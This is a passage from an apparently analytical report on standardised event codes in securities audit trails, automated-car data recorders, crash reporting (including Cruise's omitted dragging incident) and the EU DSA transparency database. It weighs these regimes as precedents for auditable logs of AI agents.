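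Duplicates arise whenever firms pass orders on. If one broker sends an order for 1,000 shares to another and both log it, a reader who can't tell that the two entries describe the same order will count 2,000 shares.

The staff eventually used more than 5.3 billion order-book records from four exchanges. They needed nearly five months to build an accurate picture, which covered an estimated 90 per cent of the day's activity. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September. The CFTC, which regulates futures, had finished its own analysis of the main share-index futures contract by early July. Its task was much easier because it had one contract to study instead of thousands of shares.

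The reconstruction showed that buy orders became scarce first in the futures contract and then in the shares. Regulators needed to know this order to explain how the crash had spread. The two main obstacles to establishing it were missing links between records and mismatched timestamps, which a shared vocabulary alone would not have fixed.

### Rule 613

The SEC proposed Rule 613 on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to plan a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), to record the creation, routing, modification, cancellation and execution of every order. Firms would timestamp each event using synchronised clocks and give each customer an identifier that stayed the same across brokers.

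Under the old system, a customer could appear under a different name at each broker, so someone who spread a manipulative scheme across five brokers was very hard to find. The system also caused false alarms, because the combined orders of a broker's customers could look suspicious even when no single customer had done anything unusual. An auditor who cannot tell which delegation an AI agent was acting under has much the same problem.

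The SEC relaxed two parts of its proposal after brokers and exchanges commented on it. It had proposed that every firm report in one format and that every order keep one identifier throughout its life. The final rule allows several formats, provided that the central database gives regulators the data in a uniform format. Firms may also use their own order numbers if the database can link them accurately. Much of the translation can therefore happen at the central database, which is cheaper for firms with existing systems. This works only if the firms' records contain the distinctions that regulators need.

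The EU (2017) faced a similar problem with order types. According to its rules on order records, trading venues invent many types and classify them in their own ways, which may prevent authorities from replaying order books consistently. Venues therefore keep their detailed labels but should also classify each order as a limit order, if it can trade now, or a stop order, if it can trade only after the price reaches a set level. Shops could similarly add a shared code, "refund", to their agents' logs.

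CAT reporting began in a limited way after long delays, with exchanges reporting before brokers, according to A-Team Insight's *US Consolidated Audit Trail Swings into Action*. A FINRA subsidiary now operates the database (FINRA annual financial report, 2026).

### One order through two firms

Suppose a saver asks her broker to buy 300 shares. The broker passes the order to a trading firm, which sells her the shares from its own holdings. The two firms would report four main events.

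| Time | Firm | Code | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker | MENO | It received a new order |
| 10:00:00.040 | Broker | MEOR | It routed the order to the trading firm |
| 10:00:00.055 | Trading firm | MEOA | It accepted the order from the broker |
| 10:00:00.090 | Trading firm | MEOT | It executed the trade |

Each firm has its own number for the order, but the MEOR and MEOA records also share a routing number. The database uses the routing number to join them, so an auditor sees one order for 300 shares. Firms can also split, combine and reroute orders, and CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025) is a manual of worked examples for these more complicated cases.

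Because both firms report the handover, each firm's record can be checked against the other's. If the trading firm omits its MEOA, the broker's MEOR has no matching record. Under OATS, FINRA could see such mismatches but neither firm corrected them, so the audit trail retained what the SEC called a "small but permanent" number of events that could not be reconciled.

The codes describe what happened to the order and often differ from the name of the message the software sent. Brokers commonly exchange orders in a message format called FIX. When the saver's broker forwards her order, it sends a FIX "new order" message, but the CAT code is MEOR because the order already existed and the broker is only routing it. The trading firm accepts the order with a FIX "execution report", although it has not executed anything yet. A CAT record that copied the message name would be wrong in both cases,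 and an agent's log that copies a tool's name could be wrong in the same way.

Specialists can get this translation wrong too. In *Feedback/questions on FIX-CAT mapping*, a user named Xavier pointed out that the FIX messages lacked a field needed for CAT. The maintainers replied that the gap had been identified in the mapping for only one message type, and listed four others that should have had the field.

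### Rejected reports

OATS ran over 152 checks on each order event and more than 40 billion checks a day, which implies about 260 million events a day. It rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, or roughly 0.16 per cent if each report held one event. The checks found entries that were badly formed or contradicted the same firm's other entries, so a broker that consistently reported a valid but false code would have passed.

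According to CAT NMS Plan's *CAIS Report Card Webinar* (2025), CAT's error rate for customer data used to reflect only the current month's submissions. If the database rejected a customer's record in January and the broker never repaired it, it did not count against the broker in March. The operators therefore planned to base the rate on unique customers and accounts, starting with the October 2025 report card. An auditor of AI agents should likewise ask whether a firm's published error rate includes old errors that nobody has fixed.

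Brokers still make mistakes after years of CAT reporting. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* summarises FINRA's (2025) annual review, which found incomplete, inaccurate and late reports. The review also criticised brokers for correcting errors poorly and not supervising the outside companies that report for them. These findings come from inspections and don't show how common the failures are across the industry.

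The SEC expected CAT to let its staff detect manipulation spread across brokers, assess tips quickly and sometimes freeze the proceeds of a fraud before the culprits moved them abroad. It made these predictions before the database existed, so they are weak evidence of how much CAT has helped investigators.

### Disputes over cost and privacy

The SEC first estimated that creating CAT would cost about $4 billion, assuming that firms would build very large systems from scratch and report in real time. The final rule let them report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and the SEC said its estimate might no longer hold.

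Brokers and exchanges have argued for years about who should pay for CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's order dividing the costs between them. In 2026 FINRA began charging brokers $38.96 million for past costs, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice. The exchanges and FINRA are covering their own share of $106 million by cancelling loans they made to CAT, and they bear a further $83 million that they cannot pass on. The brokers' fee is $0.000002 a share, so the saver's 300 shares would add six hundredths of a cent to a broker's bill. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) announced separate fees for CAT's budget from May to December 2026.

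The rule has raised privacy concerns since it was proposed in 2010, when commenters worried that someone could steal a database of every investor's trades. The SEC responded by requiring stronger security policies, and in February 2025 it also exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Regulators can still link one person's orders through a coded identifier, but they have to ask the broker who the person is. This compromise seems sensible for agent logs too, since an auditor usually needs to know that the same customer was refused five times before needing to know her name.

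### What an automated car must store

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and hand control back to the driver when necessary. Each car must have a data store that records at least these events:

- activation of the system;
- deactivation, with one of four reasons: the driver used the off switch, steered, or pressed the accelerator or the brake while holding the wheel;
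- a transition demand, in which the system asks the driver to take over, with one of seven reasons: a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, braking by the driver or acceleration by the driver;
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
- the start of an emergency manoeuvre;
- the end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder;
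- a detected collision;
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because nobody has taken over;
- a severe failure of the automated system;
- a severe failure of the vehicle.

Each entry has a code, a reason where one applies, the date, and the time to the second. A later version of the regulation added lane changes.

Suppose a car hits a barrier and its store contains four entries:

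1. At 14:02:10 the driver activated the system.
2. At 14:31:05 the system demanded a handover because of an unplanned event.
3. At 14:31:12 the driver deactivated the system by steering.
4. At 14:31:15 the car detected a collision.

The human had been driving for three seconds when the car hit the barrier. Without the third entry, investigators reading the log would conclude that the system was still in control. Without the log, they would depend on the driver's memory and the manufacturer's interpretation of its own software, and both parties have an interest in the answer.

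The codes do not establish who was at fault. A driver who receives control three seconds before a collision may have had no chance to avoid it, and the store does not record what the cameras captured. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, claims only that recorded handovers help determine "operational responsibility" at the time of an incident.

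UN officials have described the purpose of the data store in different ways. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says the working group's task is to record data that can establish the cause of a crash and the status of the system and the driver. A later session report from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, gives priority to safety monitoring and knowing when the system was in control. Others may use the data to decide liability, but that was not the main goal.

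Small wording changes can change what a car records. The same session report describes a proposal to replace the event "abortion of lane change procedure" with "abortion of lane change manoeuvre". The procedure begins with the indicator, whereas the manoeuvre begins when the car starts to cross the line. Under the new name, a car that signals and then stays in its lane has not aborted a manoeuvre. A combined count of aborted lane changes from cars built to the two definitions would therefore mix different events.

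The EU has said it intends to add Regulation No. 157 to its list of compulsory UN rules. For more general automated driving, UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) records that governments endorsed guidance on data storage in June 2025 and were discussing how to include it in a broader regulation. The guidance covers similar events, such as activation, deactivation and fallback responses, and adds continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around a collision.

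### Disengagements in California

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required firms testing automated cars to report their "disengagements" each year. Journalists and investors often compared firms by miles driven per disengagement. In the year to November 2025, test cars covered more than 9 million miles, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*.

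The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode after the technology fails, or when safe operation requires the test driver to take over. The second condition depends on judgement. Suppose a test driver takes the wheel because a cyclist ahead is wobbling. One firm replays the scene in a simulator, finds that the car would have braked in time and leaves the event out of its report. Another firm reports every such takeover. Both can defend their reading, but the first firm's cars will appear better even if both firms' cars drive equally well.

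The California DMV has described the event inconsistently. Its announcement of the 2025 figures refers to drivers taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern". Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its new rules, says that firms had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the regulation. Given this inconsistency, dozens of competing firms probably did not all interpret the requirement the same way.

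The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). It dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test firms now report a system failure, which is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, only if the test driver takes over in response. Commenters on the draft had asked for this change, arguing that the old rule led firms to report too many harmless events. The change also benefits test firms by giving them fewer events to publish.

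The word "reliably" leaves some room for judgement, but other new measures leave less. Automotive Fleet lists immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, which a car can largely measure on its own. The new figures will be hard to compare with the old ones because precautionary takeovers no longer count, and nobody can remove them from earlier totals unless the firm recorded the reason for each in enough detail.

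California has also added a source of records that the firms do not control. According to Inside Global Tech, police officers have been able to issue a notice since 1 July 2026 when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, chose a more objective trigger. Its standing order of June 2021 requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the current test is whether the system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash caused a listed result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag.

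A company can check most of these criteria without judging whether its car drove well. The 30-second window closes a loophole, because a crash still counts if the system hands control to the driver just before impact. NHTSA still had to revise the definition of "engaged" in 2023, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explained to their legal clients in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

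Critics disagree about whether the order covers too much or too little. Marsh (2026), writing on behalf of a company in the industry, argues in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that the term "crash" is too broad because it includes events that manufacturers cannot influence. Consumer Reports complains in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the latest version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that under-report. That version has applied since 16 June 2025, and NHTSA invited comments on the programme until 25 June 2026.

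Comparing companies' crash counts also requires knowing how far their cars drove. A company with five crashes in 1 million miles has two and a half times the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in 10 million miles. Similarly, an auditor comparing refunds and refusals across shops would need the total number of claims as well as the coded decisions.

### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

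Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day. The form required a narrative covering "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that closed the reporting case, neither the first report, on 3 October, nor the ten-day report, on 11 October, mentioned that the car had moved again or dragged the woman. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November.

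The omission came to light because NHTSA had a video of the crash that contradicted the written account. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise staff tried to show the agency the video that morning, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. The staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day, before it filed the first report.

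California's DMV said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the video Cruise showed DMV staff ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging that followed from another agency. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was NHTSA.

Cruise gave a different account after hiring the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. It said that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October, but that its staff had meant to disclose it by playing the full video and answering questions. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contained almost nothing about how Cruise had dealt with General Motors.

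Several authorities imposed penalties:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023, both because the car's behaviour was unsafe and because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, ordered Cruise to pay $112,500, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024) reported. Cruise had offered $75,000. The CPUC had calculated the higher sum as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the full details.
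- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024, with at least two years of extra reporting on Cruise's mileage, software updates and traffic violations.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. Cruise admitted this in November 2024 and agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms.

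The fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for Cruise's reporting rather than the driving. They were possible partly because the form specified what the narrative had to contain. If NHTSA had asked only for "a description of the incident", Cruise could have argued more plausibly that it had given one. Some employees later said they had thought the narrative needed to cover only the collision, but the words "post-crash details" made that hard to defend.

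The case also shows a limit of coding. Cruise correctly reported the event as a crash but left the worst part, the dragging, out of the free text. A count of crashes by company would have included the event and looked complete. A separate compulsory yes-or-no question, such as "Did the vehicle move again after it first stopped?", might have helped. The employee who drafted the first report later said he had not known about the dragging, and having to answer the question would have given him a reason to ask.

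Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. In the October case, a video and a badly injured pedestrian gave NHTSA a reason to look closely. Omissions from reports of minor incidents can easily remain until someone has a reason to review those reports.

### How far the comparison with agents carries

These regimes have short lists of actions. A broker can receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and a lane-keeping system has about a dozen events to record. The lists are also fairly stable, because shares and motorways change slowly. A general-purpose agent may have fifty tools, and its owner can add more at any time. If regulators had to revise "engaged" and "disengagement" for machines that only drive, they would probably have to revise a list for general agents much more often.

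Comparisons in trading are also easier because two firms report the same event. A refund involves the bank as well as the shop, so an auditor could match their records much as CAT matches routes with acceptances. Payments therefore seem a good place to start with compulsory codes for agents. The list of possible events is also short, and banks already keep precise records.

Refusals are much harder to check, because the bank has no record of them. The customer knows that the agent turned down her claim, but she does not file reports in a standard format. Unless the auditor hears from her, the only account available is the record coded by the firm that refused her, and the firm may choose a milder code for what it did.

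## The European database of coded content-moderation decisions

When a social network removes a post, usually only the network has a record of the decision, as with a refused refund. The European Union requires online platforms to report every such decision using one set of codes, and it publishes the reports. This database is probably the closest existing equivalent to a shared log for AI agents, because hundreds of companies report to it and software makes a large share of the decisions.

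The database exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 17 requires any company that hosts users' content to send the user a "statement of reasons" when it restricts that content for being illegal or against its terms. Article 24(5) requires online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, to also send each statement to the public DSA Transparency Database. The Commission opened the database on 25 September 2023 for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Other platforms have had to submit their statements since 17 February 2024.

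### From a decision to a public record

The European Commission's *Research API*, a guide for researchers, shows a record that Amazon filed in July 2024. Amazon had disabled listings in Germany for products that did not comply with the German law on electrical equipment. According to the record, software detected the listings, the decision was partly automated, and Amazon acted on its own initiative.

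A statement like this goes through five steps:

1. The platform finds the content itself or receives a notice about it. Anyone can send a notice, but "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations, get priority.
2. The platform decides on a restriction and tells the user why.
3. It removes personal data and files the statement, either through a web form or through an automatic connection that takes up to 100 statements at a time.
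4. The database checks the format. It rejects a statement that lacks a compulsory field or contains a value that is not on the list, and one faulty statement blocks the whole batch.
5. The statement becomes public the next day. Anyone can search for it for 180 days and download it in a daily file for 540 days. The Commission then moves the file to its own archive, and the public can see only totals, for the last five years.

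The main coded fields, as the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists them, are these:

| Field | What it records | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the platform restricted | Codes for visibility (such as removal, demotion or a label), payments, service and account; at least one is compulsory |
| Ground | The kind of rule the platform relied on | Illegal content, or content against the terms |
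| Category | The kind of problem | Sixteen values, such as "Scams and/or fraud" and "Self-harm" |
| Source | What prompted the decision | An ordinary notice under the DSA, a trusted flagger's notice, another notification, or the platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Whether software found the content | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Whether software made the decision | Fully, partially or not automated |

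The decision codes describe the effects of decisions, so a regulator can count removals across platforms. The database does not hold the post or listing itself, so an outsider can check that a code is on the list but not that it fits the content. The schema also has no field for the result of an appeal, so the database does not show which removals a platform later reversed.

### The revision of July 2025

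The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports, which give totals rather than individual decisions. The reports' format and categories used to differ between platforms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, and on 1 July 2025 the European Commission revised the database's schema to match them.

The revision added categories for consumer information, cyber violence, cyber violence against women, and notices that do not specify the type of illegal content. It dropped "Pornography or sexualized content" and "Non-consensual behaviour", with no designated replacement for either. It also replaced "Scope of platform service" with a catch-all code, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

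The Commission's table of old and new codes pairs these last two, but the new name is much broader. An analyst who joined them into one series might see a jump in July 2025 that came partly from the change of definition. Older statements keep their old codes, so anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 has to account for that change.

The European Commission lists no further revision of the schema in 2026. The first reports using the new templates were due by the end of February that year. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) pointed out that anyone could now check a platform's report against its statements in the database, because the categories match.

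### 3.8 billion statements in six months

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *Welcome to the DSA Transparency Database!* page reported 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The most common category was the catch-all "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

The platforms had coded 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated, but this figure depends on how each platform interprets the field. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but coded none of their statements as fully automated. The field also does not distinguish a simple keyword filter from an AI model, so it does not show how many decisions AI made.

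Researchers began using the database within months of its launch. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) studied 156 million statements that social media platforms submitted over two months, and found that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed 195 million statements in the first version of their study. They concluded that the platforms complied formally but left out many optional details, and that some statements contradicted the platforms' own reports.

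*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined all 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, not just those from social media. Google Shopping filed 52 per cent of them, most often because promotional text was laid over a product image. Nearly two-thirds of the sample came from shopping services, which earlier debates about content moderation had largely ignored.

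### Illegal, or only against the terms

In this sample, platforms gave a breach of their own terms as the ground for 99.8 per cent of decisions and illegality for 0.2 per cent. These figures cover only the ground field. A statement with the ground "against the terms" can still give a more specific reason in its category, such as "Scams and/or fraud".

Some of the 99.8 per cent of content reported as breaching platforms' terms may also have been illegal. Among the breaches of terms that Amazon reported, 4.7 per cent cited the German packaging law and 3.1 per cent the German law on electrical equipment. Given Amazon's share of the sample, that comes to about 1.1 million statements. All the platforms together marked only 261,458 statements as illegal content, so counting these Amazon statements as illegal content would have multiplied that total by about five.

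Facebook did the reverse, entering a reference to section 3.2 of its own terms of service in the field for the law that the content had broken. Both companies used valid codes, and the database accepted them.

Content can break both the law and a platform's terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest state in their reports that they file such cases under the terms. The schema also has an optional yes-or-no field for content that broke the terms and was also illegal. Trujillo and colleagues found that, of eight large social media platforms, only Snapchat used this field systematically in the second half of 2025, marking 28.9 per cent of its cases as both. If the field were compulsory, a regulator could count illegal content whichever ground the platform cited.

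### Stock sentences and residual codes

Platforms must also describe the facts behind each decision in their own words, in up to 5,000 characters. In November 2023, Google Shopping used one standard paragraph in 99.5 per cent of its statements. In 98.5 per cent of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own investigation, which the source field already records. Facebook and Instagram shared two sentences, one for decisions about content and one for decisions about accounts. The optional link to the rule was empty in 99.9 per cent of statements.

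AliExpress wrote mostly in Chinese, but its explanations named the product and the fault, for example that the seller had selected the wrong brand. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day cannot write each explanation by hand, but these entries suggest that large platforms could also automate more specific explanations.

The restriction codes had a different problem. According to Kaushal and colleagues, platforms coded 0.08 per cent of visibility restrictions as "demotion" (making content harder to find) and 8 per cent as "other", for which the schema requires a short description. Half of these descriptions said that a video was not eligible for recommendation in TikTok's main feed, and another 38 per cent said "Limited distribution".

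Both are arguably demotions. If so, the real share was about 7 per cent, nearly ninety times the coded figure. Nobody could have noticed this without the compulsory descriptions. "Other restriction" was still the third most common type of restriction in September 2026.

Platforms also use "other" when the list lacks a suitable code. The codes for content type include text, image and video but not accounts. More than three-quarters of Meta's statements in the second half of 2025 had the content type "other", and in all of these Meta had added that the item was an account. The Commission could fix this by adding a code for accounts.

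Pinterest coded every item as "other" and labelled 99.7 per cent of them "Pin", its name for any post. A Pin can be an image or a video, and the list has codes for both. Adding a new code would not help, because Pinterest did not use the existing ones.

### Two true descriptions of one decision

If a marketplace removes a listing for a flick knife, which its terms forbid, either of two categories would be accurate. One is "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products". The other is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", whose subcategories include goods "not permitted to be offered on the platform". If one marketplace uses the first category for 10,000 knife listings and a rival uses the second for another 10,000, a regulator who searches only the first category will find half of them.

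In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) identified this overlap from the published schema. The residual category also has subcategories for nudity, adult sexual material and age-specific restrictions, although "Protection of minors" has its own subcategory for age restrictions. The reporting template that the wedding website Bodas.net filled in for its *2024 Transparency Report* also lists nudity, age restrictions and unpermitted goods under the residual category.

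Their argument applies beyond these duplicates. Anything that breaks a specific prohibition in a platform's terms also breaks the terms, so the residual category accurately describes every such decision. They write that a platform "chooses between two true descriptions with no rule of choice".

The word "other" could be read to mean that a platform should use the category only when no specific one fits. That reading would settle most cases of fraud but not the knife case, because the residual category has a subcategory that fits it. A written order of precedence, such as "use a specific category whenever one applies", would easily solve the problem. Platforms can also add a second category and more detailed keywords, which would let a regulator find knife cases coded under the residual category, but both fields are optional and platforms seldom use them.

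Some specific categories also overlap. "Cyber violence against women" falls entirely within "Cyber violence", so a regulator can compare platforms on the narrower category only if they all use it whenever it applies.

This part of the study is convincing because anyone can check it against the schema. The rest is an experiment on the platforms' rules. Ranucci and colleagues collected 480 policy documents in July 2026 and kept 447, from 31 services, after removing those that were purely procedural or not in English. They divided the documents into passages of up to 8,000 characters and asked the language model GPT-4.1 which of seventeen categories each passage addressed. The model received the official subcategories and 20 worked examples, and had to quote evidence for each match. (The Commission's schema lists sixteen categories. The study's list also has "Not captured by any high-level category".)

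The model made 6,225 assignments. The residual category was the most common, with 1,330, followed by intellectual property, with 753. The residual category was also the only one assigned at all 31 services, and it often appeared together with a specific category, including 352 times with scams.

Ranucci and colleagues argue that platforms may overuse the residual category partly because of the schema's design, since a model with no legal risk to avoid also tended to select it. They cite the 99.8 per cent figure as evidence of overuse, but that figure measures the ground for decisions, not their category.

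The model's choices only weakly support the argument. One of the researchers, who had no legal training, coded 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The researcher agreed with 30 per cent of the model's assignments, and the model matched 43 per cent of the researcher's. The F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, was 0.351.

Agreement was lowest on the residual category, where the annotator accepted only 12 per cent of the model's choices and mostly picked a specific category instead. If the annotator was right, a careful reader can usually avoid the residual category, and the schema is less at fault than the study suggests. A passage of 8,000 characters may also ban scams, counterfeits and weapons in one list, so it can receive two categories even if those categories don't overlap. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and base their main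 claim on the schema. They also note that they studied written rules, not how platforms enforce them.

One of Ranucci and colleagues' criticisms does not depend on the model. Fourteen of the categories name harms, but many rules in a platform's terms have nothing to do with harm. A marketplace may suspend a seller for failing to verify an address, and no specific category covers that. They propose a compulsory field for the kind of rule, with values such as harm-based, commercial, procedural or eligibility. They also propose a common core of values, with additions for particular types of service. A vocabulary for AI agents would need something similar, because an agent may refuse a refund over suspected fraud or because the customer missed the deadline.

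### The database against the platforms' own reports

Trujillo and colleagues made the check that the Commission had said was now possible, comparing 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with eight social media platforms' reports for the same months. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. The two columns should match.

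| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.0 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
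| X | none | 20.87 | – |

These gaps are large enough to change a comparison between companies. Pinterest took about 740 times as many actions per user as LinkedIn according to the database, but about 30 times as many according to the reports. X ranks below LinkedIn in the database because it has no actions there, but its report implies a rate per user more than four times LinkedIn's.

Even the number of users is uncertain. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

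Different codes for the same actions may explain part of Snapchat's gap. The database has 1.76 million Snapchat actions that began with an ordinary notice under the DSA, whereas Snapchat's report has 2,961. Snapchat may have filed many of its own-initiative actions under the wrong source. Even then, the database has only 2.45 million statements from Snapchat in total, so it would still be missing more than 17 million of the actions in Snapchat's report.

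X coded nearly all of its about 220,000 statements as concerning "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images, and as decisions that people made without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. They rated X's filings in the database the worst of the eight, at 1 out of 5, and its report joint best, at 4.67. They suspect that separate teams produce the filings and the report.

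Reports and statements can also disagree when their totals nearly match. YouTube's two counts of advertisements differ by less than 2 per cent, but its report gives a much higher share of automated decisions than its statements do. The gap is statistically about as large as the one between 100 and 54 per cent.

Late filing was common too, although the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". X's typical statement arrived 31 days after the decision, and TikTok's arrived after nearly 18 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision. Because of the delay, a search for TikTok's decisions from the previous week would have missed most of them.

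The new report templates cause some of the trouble. They call for the accuracy of a platform's automated moderation in each official EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported it by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements. The first figure would normally mean that its software caught fewer than two in every thousand violations, but it seems more likely that YouTube calculated it in some unusual way. The template gives both figures the same name.

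A platform writes both its statements and its report, so neither can be treated as ground truth. If the two agree, the platform may have made the same mistake in both. In securities trading, by contrast, two firms report each handover.

### A search for the 2024 election

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, used the database to examine whether platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements that eight social media platforms filed between March and October, though their figures for each platform add up to only 1.33 billion. They compared trends before the vote, between the vote and Parliament's election of the Commission president in July, and afterwards.

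Most platforms' filings grew slightly faster in the middle period. The researchers also looked for a later wave of decisions about posts from the election period but found none.

The researchers then examined the largest one-day peaks. LinkedIn's peak in May came from illegitimate job offers, and YouTube's in September from fraudulent advertisements. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, a month before the vote, but the reasons it gave were so general that the researchers could not tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

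A platform that removes a false claim about polling stations can file the decision under the schema's category for "Negative effects on civic discourse or elections", but it can also file it as a breach of its terms with no further detail. This makes it harder to tell whether platforms adjusted their moderation. Tessa and colleagues conclude that either the platforms made no real adjustments or the structure of the database hid them.

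The study is now harder to repeat because, under the Commission's retention rules, the daily files from the election itself came off the public download page around December 2025. Researchers who did not save the files need to get copies from someone who did.

### Research and enforcement

Ranucci and colleagues sum up the prevailing view among researchers as "formal compliance without substantive insight". They cite a study by Groesch and colleagues, which found that nearly half of the platforms supplied nothing meaningful beyond the compulsory codes. The criticism seems fair when applied to the reasons platforms give, because users who read that their post broke "section 3.2" learn very little about what they did wrong.

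That judgement is too harsh on the database as a whole. Outsiders previously had only each platform's totals, in whatever form it chose. They can now see how much moderation happens on shopping sites, how late each platform files and how often it claims to use automation. They also found X's missing 20 million actions, which required both the database and X's own totals. The Commission offers free software for analysing the data, and at least one private dashboard, *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, uses it to publish monthly counts for each platform.

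A platform that fails to file its statements of reasons risks an investigation and penalties. The Commission has acted against large platforms under other parts of the DSA. According to the law journal eucrim, the Commission found that X had failed to give researchers proper access to public data, and in December 2025 it accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency. The German civil-rights organisation GFF has filed a complaint about TikTok's statements of reasons, arguing that a standard reply with only a general reference to the terms does not meet Article 17.

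No study of the database has measured how often platforms choose the wrong code, because the database doesn't include the moderated content. Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give approved researchers access to platforms' internal data, but Ranucci and colleagues say this access has not proved reliable. Independent coders could estimate each platform's error rate if they had the original posts for even a few thousand randomly chosen statements.

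## Evidence from medical billing and credit refusals, where the coder has a stake

The patient's medical record, or chart, is usually available to auditors in American health care, unlike the posts behind the European moderation database, so auditors can compare the chart with the code. Hospitals and insurers earn more from some codes than from others, so medical billing shows what happens when organisations choose codes that affect their own income. Lenders who refuse credit have a different stake, because the reason they give may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

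### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over, pays a hospital a set price for each stay, based on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). A coder reads the chart and lists the main diagnosis and any secondary ones, and software uses the list to assign the DRG. Many DRGs have two versions, with a higher price for patients with complications. Suppose a hospital receives $8,000 for a bowel operation without complications and $13,000 for one with them. If the coder notices a low sodium level in the laboratory results and adds it as a diagnosis, the hospital may earn $5,000 more for the same operation.

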